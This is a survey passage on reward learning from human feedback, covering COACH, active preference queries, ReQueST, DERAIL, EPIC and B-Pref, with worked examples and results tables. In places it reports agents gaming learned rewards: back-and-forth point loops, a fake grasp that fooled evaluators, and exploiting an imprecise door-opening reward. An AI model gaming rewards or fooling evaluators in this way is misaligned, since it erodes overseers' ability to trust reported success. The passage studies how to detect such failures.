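Deep TAMER assumes that the trainer has a fixed opinion of each action in each situation. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people do not give feedback this way.

They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. After each step, the workers moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats). The dog's behavior was in fact programmed in advance. In the first two rounds, it behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the worker's group, but in the third round it behaved acceptably for everyone.

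The workers' median rating for the first step of the third round was 24 if the dog had behaved badly before, −23.5 if it had behaved acceptably and −18 if it had behaved well. People praised the step if it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and punished it otherwise. Individual ratings varied a lot, but the difference between the ratings after bad behavior and those in the other two cases was statistically significant.

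This is a problem if an algorithm treats the ratings as rewards, because a reward function must always give the same step the same value. A model trained on the ratings of the first two groups would predict a value near zero, which matches neither group's ratings.

Treating approval as reward can also create loops like the "reward pits" of the 2018 Atari agents. If a trainer gives a dog 1 point for each step toward the goal and takes away only half a point for each step back, the dog can keep earning points by going back and forth.

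MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback is closer to an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than what the agent usually does. (Knox and colleagues later use an advantage that compares an action with the best one available.) Suppose three actions lead to total future rewards of 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the first action, the second has an advantage of about 5 and deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always takes the third, the second has an advantage of about −5 and the third about 0. This would also explain why trainers praise an agent less as it improves.

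Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore has no reward model. Positive feedback directly makes the agent's recent actions more probable and negative feedback makes them less probable, so the policy stops changing when the trainer stops giving feedback.

One of the authors used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviors, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. The trainer pressed buttons worth +1, +4 or −1 on a game controller. With +1 and −1, an action's share of the credit halved for every half second since the robot took it. With +4, it halved only about every four minutes, so one press could reinforce a long sequence of actions. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and pressed +4. Afterward, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

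The original TAMER learned three of the five behaviors but tended to forget them. In one test, the trainer used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still near the ball, and also taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward. TAMER had treated the single reward as a new, lower estimate of the value of staying still, which was now below its estimate for driving forward.

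The robot demonstration is weak evidence that other people could use COACH. The only trainer was an expert, the researchers designed the image features by hand, and they reported no success rates. COACH also leaves no learned reward that could train another agent. Its guarantee of reaching at least a local optimum assumes that the trainer's feedback equals the advantage, which depends on the agent's policy, but trainers can only guess that policy by watching the agent. Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can behave suboptimally even when the feedback does follow the advantage (*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, 2021). They propose a variant and prove that it converges with this and two other kinds of feedback.

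Comparing two clips avoids part of this problem. The person judges each clip against the other, so their answer depends less on what they have come to expect of the agent.

### Questions that rule out the most rewards

Christiano and colleagues (2017) build their questions from clips the agent has already produced. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) instead compute two new vehicle or robot trajectories for each question. They use an optimizer to search for the pair of physically feasible trajectories whose comparison should rule out the most candidate rewards.

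This is practical because they assume a simple reward, a weighted sum of known features. Suppose a self-driving car's reward is

reward = w₁ × speed + w₂ × distance to other cars

and the program has to find out how much a passenger cares about each. Trajectory A scores 3 for speed and 1 for distance, and trajectory B scores 1 and 3. The program starts with four equally likely pairs of weights and calculates the probability of choosing A with the Bradley–Terry formula:

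| w₁, w₂ | Reward of A | Reward of B | Probability of choosing A | Belief after the passenger chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 44% |
| 0.8, 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.60 | 30% |
| 0.6, 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 0, 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.12 | 6% |

The last column is each starting belief of 25% multiplied by the probability in the fourth column, then rescaled so that the column adds up to 100%. Before rescaling, the results add up to 50%, so the answer removed half of the total. If the passenger chose B, that answer would also remove half.

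If A instead scored 3 on both features and B scored 1 on both, all four candidates would predict that the passenger will choose A, with probabilities between 0.88 and 0.94. That answer would remove only 9%, while the unlikely answer B would remove 91%. The program therefore scores each question by the smaller of the two percentages and looks for the pair of trajectories with the highest score.

This rule gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical trajectories, even though comparing them teaches the program nothing. Every candidate gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so either answer removes half of the total, the highest possible minimum. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) gives an approximation that avoids this extreme case. But according to *APReL* (2021), a software library for such methods,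 the rule still often produces pairs that look very similar. The library also offers later alternatives, such as choosing the question whose answer is expected to provide the most information, a measure on which an identical pair scores zero.

In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues found that their method learned the reward faster than methods that did not choose questions actively or did not compute new trajectories. They also tested it with real users.

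### One demonstration and 15 questions

Palan and colleagues noticed that computed questions are slow to find roughly the right region of weights but work well after that. They therefore start with a demonstration. A set of weights becomes more plausible the more reward it gives to what the person did. If the passenger in the example first drove the car themselves and scored 2.5 for speed and 1.5 for distance, the belief that they care only about distance would fall from 25% to 9% before the first question.

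The researchers tested this on three simulated tasks in which they knew the true weights. After one demonstration, the program learned as much from 10 questions as it otherwise learned from 30 in driving, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with a robot arm. In the robot arm task, where good demonstrations were harder to produce, three demonstrations worked less well than one.

They then asked 15 people to teach a real robot arm to reach a target while avoiding a block and staying close to the table. Each person trained the robot in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. The researchers used each learned reward to train the robot in simulation before showing people the result. Significantly more participants preferred the robot trained with questions (p = 0.02). The robot trained only with demonstrations often did not try to reach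 the target, because its reward put too much weight on avoiding the block.

Participants did not find answering the questions easier than demonstrating. The program needed about 45 seconds to compute each question, or 11 minutes for all 15, and one person found it hard to tell what the two trajectories were supposed to show. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) computes several questions at once, which reduces the waiting but requires more questions.

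The small number of questions depends on having the right features. In the robot study, the three features were the arm's distance from the target, its height and its distance from the block. Participants had been told to care about exactly these three things, so the program only had to learn how to weigh them.

If a feature is missing, the program misinterprets the answers. Suppose the passenger in the car chooses trajectory B because A, the faster one, includes hard braking. The program can only explain the choice by speed or distance, so it infers that the passenger wants more distance. If fast trajectories usually involve hard braking, further questions will reinforce the mistake. A neural network that learns from images could in principle learn to detect braking on its own, but the 2017 experiments needed hundreds or thousands of comparisons, not 15. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian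 Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible statistical model, which allows features to combine in more complicated ways but can't recover information that no feature contains.

### Judging behavior that has not happened

The computed driving questions are meant to reveal what a person wants. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), which also uses computed behavior to find mistakes in the reward model before an agent acts on it.

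First, a program explores the environment at random and learns to predict what each action will lead to. It then uses these predictions to generate four kinds of hypothetical behavior:

- behavior on which four reward models disagree
- behavior with the highest predicted reward, which may reveal reward hacking
- behavior with the lowest predicted reward, which provides examples of danger
- behavior unlike anything the person has judged so far

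The person labels every step of this behavior as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward models are trained on the labels. In the navigation test, a good step has a reward of 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. If the models give a step a 50% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe, its predicted reward is 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.5, so the agent will tend to avoid it.

In that test, an agent has to reach a goal on a square map without entering a trap. The agent starts far from the trap during training and close to it in the final test. The reward model had been trained on neutral positions in the lower left and good ones further up and to the right, so it wrongly predicted even higher rewards past the goal in the same direction. The program's first high-reward examples were in the upper right corner. The simulated user labeled them neutral, which corrected the mistake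 before any agent had acted on it.

ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Two alternatives that only collected feedback on behavior in the training environment learned to recognize none of them, and their agents failed 75% of the time. However, Reddy and colleagues designed this task as a sanity check that favored their method. ReQueST could get feedback on any point on the map, while the alternatives rarely got near the trap. In tests from the agent's usual starting position, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives and sometimes did worse.

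A more realistic test used an image-based racing game, with the same conditions in training and testing. ReQueST again did better, mainly because the alternatives rarely had people judge examples of driving off the road. Examples with the lowest predicted reward helped most. Without limits on the scenes it could invent, the program produced incomprehensible ones, so the researchers had it start from real images and stay close to what was possible under its model.

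All users in the 2019 experiments were programs that knew the true reward, so they could correctly label strange images where a person might have had to guess. The method also can't find a fault that the person doesn't see, such as the fake grasp that fooled OpenAI's evaluators, or one that its model of the environment can't represent. The random exploration used to train this model may be dangerous for a real robot. Reddy and colleagues suggest using recordings of safe expert behavior instead, and point out that one model can serve many tasks.

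### What each method demands of a person

| Method | What the person does | When | Who gave the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep TAMER | Signals approval or disapproval | While the agent acts | Nine trainers |
| COACH | Signals approval or disapproval | While the robot acts | One of the authors |
| Sadigh and colleagues | Chooses between two computed trajectories | Before the final behavior | Simulated and real users |
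| Palan and colleagues | Gives one demonstration and answers 15 questions | Before the robot trains | 15 participants |
| ReQueST | Labels each step of imagined behavior | Before the agent acts | Simulated users only |

Live approval needs no waiting, but the trainer has to keep up with the agent and can't stop to think. The trainer's mistakes affect the agent's behavior immediately, although the trainer can see this and correct them. People can take their time over computed questions, but nobody corrects the reward once the robot starts training on it, as with T-REX.

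ReQueST is the only one of these methods that deliberately looks for behavior the reward model overrates. It may also be the most tedious for the person labeling. In the racing game, each round includes one example of each of four kinds, and each example is 50 steps long, so a person would have to label 200 steps per round. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people could compare examples instead, but they did not test this.

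The experiments can't show which method uses people's time best, because they involved different tasks, algorithms and users.

### Comparing types of feedback directly

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tests six types of feedback on the same tasks, as a fair comparison requires. They include ratings from 1 to 10 and comparisons that allow ties. A rating can carry up to 3.3 bits of information and such a comparison up to 1.6, so a model could learn more per answer from ratings if people gave them consistently.

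In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated simulated robot behavior, and they frequently gave different ratings to attempts with similar true rewards. Agents trained on their ratings still did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings. This suggests that inconsistent ratings can be useful, but it doesn't show whether the same people would have taught the agents more with comparisons.

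*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, comparisons rule out more possible rewards than demonstrations or corrections of the robot's behavior do. A comparison can involve any two trajectories, including ones that start in different places, while a demonstration only shows that one trajectory is at least as good as others with the same starting point.

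The proof concerns what all possible comparisons would reveal together if every answer were correct, so it doesn't contradict Palan and colleagues, who found that a single demonstration was worth 10 to 25 questions. Someone with time for only 15 answers may still do better to begin with a demonstration.

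## How reward learning was tested and benchmarked

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers had no common test for learned rewards. Most teams hid a known reward from the agent, trained the agent on the learned reward, and reported its final score on the hidden one. But each team chose its own tasks, source of answers and learning algorithm, so it is hard to tell from scores in different papers which method learns better rewards.

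### What a final score leaves out

A low score may come from a bad reward model, wrong answers, or an algorithm that fails to maximize a good reward. In Enduro, for example, the 2017 agents learned nothing from the oracle's comparisons, but the 2018 DQN agents learned well from such comparisons, probably because they used a different learning algorithm.

An agent can score well even if its learned reward is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C. If the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A and gets a perfect score, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst outcome. Ibarz and colleagues had already tested the learned reward itself by plotting it against the true reward and training new agents on frozen reward models, but most papers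 did less of this testing.

### Inverse reinforcement learning on two games

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018), Tucker, Gleave and Russell tried to learn rewards for games from demonstrations alone. Algorithms trained on the real score already beat humans in 70% of Atari games, but no inverse reinforcement learning algorithm had reached human level in any of them.

The experiments started with an adversarial method that had worked on simulated robots. As in GAIL, the agent earns reward when a second network, the discriminator, mistakes its behavior for an expert's. A difficult robot task has 376 input numbers, while four downscaled Atari frames have 28,224 (84 × 84 × 4). The expert was a PPO agent trained on the true score, and the method learned from eight of its recorded trajectories.

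With only the changes needed to process images, the method never beat random play on Atari. Tucker and colleagues then trained the discriminator on behavior from several past versions of the agent, because the latest 1,024 steps were too few. They also kept the average and spread of the rewards fixed, and in some runs compressed each image into a short list of numbers before passing it to the discriminator.

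In Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, the best versions came close to the expert, though results varied a lot between runs. In Enduro, the improved versions scored some points, while the unimproved one scored zero and the expert scored more than 400. The agents had learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars.

Brown and colleagues later summarized this work as showing that such methods fail on Atari "even with near-optimal demonstrations and extensive parameter tuning". That summary is a little harsh, but the agent had learned only part of the goal, since it kept hitting other cars.

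Tucker and colleagues also tested whether the discriminator had memorized the original eight recordings of the expert, a possible cause of failure. They gave it new recordings of the same expert, and if it classified more than half of them as the agent's play, it had memorized the originals. In Enduro, compressing the images reduced memorization more than enlarging the training set did, but the larger training set improved the agent's play more, so memorization was probably not the only problem.

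They reported scores for policies trained alongside the reward, but did not test whether the finished reward could train a new agent, even in Catcher.

### DERAIL: one fault at a time

Two of the three researchers then helped build a set of small diagnostic tasks. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) compares these tasks to software unit tests. Each task tests a single ability, so a failure has few possible causes.

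| Task | What the agent has to do | What the task tests |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Take a safe route instead of a gamble that may cost 100 points | Coping with chance |
| EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− | Stay if every step earns 1, leave if every step costs 1 | Bias toward long or short episodes |
| NoisyObs | Walk to the center of a grid when 20 of its 22 inputs are random numbers | Ignoring irrelevant inputs |
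| Branching | Make ten correct choices in a row | Exploration |
| Parabola | Follow a curve | Continuous actions |
| LargestSum | Decide which half of a list of 50 numbers has the larger sum | Handling many inputs |
| InitShift | Start somewhere the expert never went | A changed starting point |
| ProcGoal | Reach a randomly placed goal on a large grid | Unfamiliar positions |
| Sort | Put four numbers in order by swapping them | Learning a general rule |

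The researchers tested several methods that learn from demonstrations and a re-implementation of the 2017 method with an oracle that gave correct answers. They ran each algorithm 15 times per task, for 500,000 steps.

The 2017 method was the only one that solved InitShift, a task in which the expert always took one branch of a small tree and the learner started on the other. The demonstrations therefore contained nothing useful, but the 2017 method could learn from comparisons of the learner's own attempts.

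The 2017 method did worse than the demonstration-based methods on Branching. An agent that chooses at random between two options at each of ten steps reaches the goal once in 1,024 attempts on average. The reward model's predictions also don't change much until the goal has appeared in its training data several times.

On the EarlyTerm tasks, some runs of the 2017 method scored perfectly and others did no better than random. Every step in these tasks has the same reward, so any two clips of equal length tie, and the reward model keeps its arbitrary initial values. Whether the agent continues the episode or ends it early then depends on luck. Christiano and colleagues had avoided this problem by removing episode endings.

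Results also varied widely between runs on other tasks. Freire and colleagues suggest that this can happen when the agent stumbles on an excellent situation it has never seen before. The reward model's prediction there is arbitrary, and probably lower than for a familiar, fairly good situation. Training then steers the agent away, so no more clips show the excellent situation and nobody can correct the prediction. Online feedback can still correct behavior that the model overrates.

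The researchers tried three remedies. The most reliable was to make the agent act randomly 10% of the time while recording clips for comparison. This did at least as well as the original method on every task. Rewarding the agent for unfamiliar behavior helped on Branching but did badly on Parabola and ProcGoal, probably because the agent explored too much. Slowing the policy's learning helped only modestly on Branching.

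The tests also revealed differences between programs meant to implement the same method. Of three versions of the imitation method GAIL, two prolonged episodes whether or not this was good, and the third ended them early. A published GAIL score may therefore depend as much on the code as on the method.

DERAIL is useful for finding faults but can't show that a method will work on a realistic task. The researchers also kept most settings at their defaults, so some of the failures might disappear with tuning.

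### EPIC: comparing two rewards without training an agent

Gleave and colleagues wanted to test the learned reward itself. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), gives the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1 and requires no training run.

Rewards are hard to compare because two that look different can still lead to the same best behavior. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does *potential shaping*, which adds reward when the agent moves to a better situation and subtracts the same amount when it moves back, apart from an adjustment for the discount factor. The agent therefore gains nothing by going back and forth.

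Suppose a robot is either at its charging dock or away from it. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends at the dock. The shaped reward adds 2 when the robot arrives and subtracts 2 when it leaves. The faulty reward adds 2 for arriving but subtracts nothing for leaving.

| Move | True | Shaped | Faulty | True and shaped, adjusted | Faulty, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away to away | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
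| Away to dock | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dock to away | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Dock to dock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The best policy under the shaped reward is still to go to the dock and stay there. Over two steps, the faulty reward gives 3 for leaving and returning but only 2 for staying, so the robot will go back and forth. Correlating the first three columns does not reveal this fault, because the true reward has a correlation of 0.83 with the shaped reward and 0.82 with the faulty one.

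EPIC therefore removes the shaping first. Without discounting, the adjusted reward for a move is

reward + average reward of moves from where it ends − average reward of moves from where it starts − overall average

Under the shaped reward, moves from "away" average 1.5, moves from the dock average −0.5, and all four moves average 0.5. The adjusted reward for going to the dock is 3 − 0.5 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as under the true reward. The adjusted rewards for the other three moves also match.

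The second step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards and convert it to a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The true and shaped rewards now have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. The true and faulty rewards have a correlation of 0.71 and a distance of 0.38. *STARC* (2023), which presents a general framework for such distances, gives an equivalent formula that scales both adjusted rewards to length 1 and takes half the distance between them.

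In larger environments, the program estimates EPIC from a sample of moves. Gleave and colleagues tested this on a maze where a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards from synthetic data in several ways, trained new agents on each reward, then moved the wall and trained agents again. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance, random behavior | Distance, mixed behavior | Score | Score with the wall moved |
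|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from exact rewards | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, positions only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, positions and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, those with a small distance also had good scores in both mazes. The policies trained alongside the two adversarial rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the same adversarial rewards failed. Scoring only the original policies, as Tucker and colleagues did, would not have revealed these failures.

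The researchers designed the Mirage reward to make EPIC, their own measure, fail. It equals the true reward except near a distant spot across the wall from where the agent starts, where it is higher than at the goal. Random behavior rarely reaches that spot, so the EPIC distance between the two rewards was only 0.02. A mixture of random and expert behavior reached it more often and exposed the fault. Like a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, EPIC can therefore reveal errors only in situations that the sample includes.

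They also prove a limit on how much true reward an agent can lose by maximizing the learned reward perfectly:

loss ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K is large if the best policies make some moves much more often than those moves appear in the sample. If ‖R‖ is 1, γ is 0.99, K is 10 and the distance is 0.07, the limit is 1,120. But if rewards stay between −1 and 1, the returns of two policies can't differ by more than 200, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. In practice, the maze results are better evidence for EPIC than the theorem is.

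EPIC also requires a true reward for comparison. For tasks where none is available, such as scrambling an egg, Gleave and colleagues suggest using a stand-in learned from a large human dataset, or checking whether rewards learned in different ways agree. Neither method can reveal a mistake that all the data share.

### B-Pref: simulated teachers with faults

In the DERAIL and EPIC experiments, the synthetic comparisons were always correct. Lee and colleagues designed B-Pref to show what happens when they aren't. They considered real people too slow and costly for a benchmark that researchers would run repeatedly, so they simulated six kinds of teacher:

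| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Chooses the clip with more true reward |
| Stochastic | Chooses with the Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of the oracle's answers |
| Skip | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Reports a tie if the clips earn similar amounts |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a clip |

The stochastic teacher errs mostly when two clips earn similar rewards. It picks the worse clip 27% of the time if they earn 30 and 31 points, but less than 1% of the time if they earn 30 and 35. The mistake teacher errs equally often on easy and hard pairs. The threshold for the skip and equal teachers is a tenth of what the agent currently earns in a typical clip. For the myopic teacher, each step counts for 10% less than the next, so the last seven steps of a 50-step clip carry about half the total weight.

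The B-Pref benchmark has two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into place. Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE, a later preference-learning method, did better than their re-implementation of the 2017 method in most environments, especially on the arm tasks. But wrong answers from the simulated "stochastic" and "mistake" teachers often lowered PEBBLE's performance too.

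On the four-legged robot, agents learned more from the teachers that skipped some pairs or called ties than from the perfect oracle. This may be because the oracle has to pick a winner even when the difference is negligible, so the reward model is trained on distinctions that don't matter.

The researchers also tried to protect PEBBLE from wrong answers by softening the labels, training the reward model to give the teacher's choice a probability of 95% instead of 100%. This barely helped. They attribute the idea to the 2017 paper, but that paper allows for random answers in a different way. If the teacher picks a clip whose predicted total reward is 10 lower than the other's, the loss is about 3 with the 2017 formula but 9.5 with the softened label. The test therefore doesn't show that the original safeguard is useless.

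All six teachers in B-Pref judge by the true reward, even if they apply it badly. The benchmark therefore leaves out teachers with a different goal, who did the most damage in 2018. The contractors who judged Pong for Ibarz and colleagues, for example, cared more about hitting the ball than about winning points. Such teachers make consistent mistakes as well as random ones, so collecting more of their answers reinforces the wrong goal.

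Later papers have kept using B-Pref's teachers. One is *RIME* (2024), which introduces a method designed to cope with wrong answers. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests RIME, PEBBLE and two other methods with mistakes that depend on what the clips show. For example, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, often picks the wrong clip when two look alike. The effects differed between tasks, and more mistakes didn't always lower the scores of methods without special protection against them. A method that copes with uniformly random mistakes may still fail with other kinds, so a ranking of methods on one kind of imperfect teacher may not hold for another.

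*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) also simulates disagreement. Its simulated users weigh several aspects of a robot's movement differently, and simulated mistakes taken from B-Pref then change 16% or 28% of their answers. These users are closer to a group of real people, but the researchers still decide in advance how they can disagree.

### Datasets with human answers

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, object that earlier benchmarks all relied on programs to give feedback. They built a tool that lets people compare clips overall or on separate qualities such as speed and posture, rate clips, mark important objects in an image, or mark key moments. Using crowdsourced workers and two rounds of filtering, they collected feedback for 30 tasks, covering more than 15 million steps. Agents trained on this feedback were competitive with agents trained on well-designed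 rewards.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) provide a smaller dataset in *Preference Transformer*. They trained agents on existing recordings, using several kinds of reward model and the same human comparisons for each. Their own model accounts for earlier events in a clip and can weight some moments more than others. The table shows average scores over eight runs.

| Tasks | True reward | Standard reward model | Preference Transformer |
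|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and Walker | 84.4 | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 74.7 |

The standard model scores each step separately, as the 2017 robot reward model did. Trained on human answers, it did far worse than the true reward in the mazes but nearly as well on the arm. The new model's better results suggest that people's judgments depend on more than a simple sum over steps, although a more powerful network could have helped for other reasons too.

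These human datasets are small. According to *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), the Hopper and Walker sets from Kim and colleagues contain 100 or 500 pairs, labeled by experts with specific criteria. As in 2017, the labelers were mostly applying a goal that someone else had written down. By contrast, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) follows a common protocol with 2,000 synthetic pairs per task.

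Researchers were still reusing existing human answers in 2026. *PrefMoE* (2026) tests a new reward model on crowdsourced comparisons for walking and maze tasks, and on another team's comparisons for a robot arm. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* also includes two sets of human comparisons, for a robot hand holding a pen and an arm pressing a button. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) has a newer dataset on aggressive and timid driving in a racing game, with 1,429 pairs derived from rankings of 79 recorded races. A race result doesn't measure driving style, so this task is closer to the problem preference learning was meant to solve.

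### Do synthetic answers predict results with people?

The most direct recent comparison is in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where researchers trained agents on seven datasets, first with synthetic answers and then with human ones. They collected human answers for the arm tasks from four people from outside robotics and used the answers from Kim and colleagues for Hopper and Walker.

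The average score was similar with synthetic answers (78.6) and human ones (75.5), but the results on individual tasks sometimes differed more. Switching from synthetic to human answers lowered the score from 108.1 to 90.8 on one Walker dataset and raised it from 105.7 to 109.3 on a Hopper dataset. The synthetic average may be slightly off, because two arm tasks have exactly the same synthetic score and spread, which could be a copying error.

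Changing the source of the answers can also change how methods compare. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) tested the Preference Transformer combined with CQL, an offline learning algorithm. This combination did much worse with synthetic answers than with human ones, while two other methods did about as well with either. The paper concludes that researchers should not treat the two kinds of answer as interchangeable. A researcher who tested only with an oracle might have rejected a method that works with people, whereas the 2018 oracle results in Pong made a method look better than it was with people.

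A close match between human and synthetic results can be misleading too. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* mostly avoids D4RL, a popular collection of recorded robot behavior that includes the Hopper and Walker datasets, because of its "survival instinct issue". Agents that learn only from recordings tend to stay close to the recorded behavior, so they can score well even with a wrong reward. If the reward hardly matters, human and synthetic answers will give similar scores. The reward does matter in some D4RL tasks, as the standard reward model's poor maze results show.

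Even the built-in reward can be a poor standard. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), the method that earned the most reward for opening a door with a robot arm had a relatively low success rate, which the researchers blame on an imprecise hand-written reward that agents could exploit. An oracle that uses this reward would pass the flaw on to the agents it trains, and a test that uses it for grading would count exploiting the flaw as success.

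Researchers can avoid this by having people judge the finished behavior as well as the training clips. *HumanTracker* (2026) takes this approach with robots that imitate a reference movement. It compares the physical quality of different robots' attempts at the same movement, modeling the comparison on pairwise human judgments.
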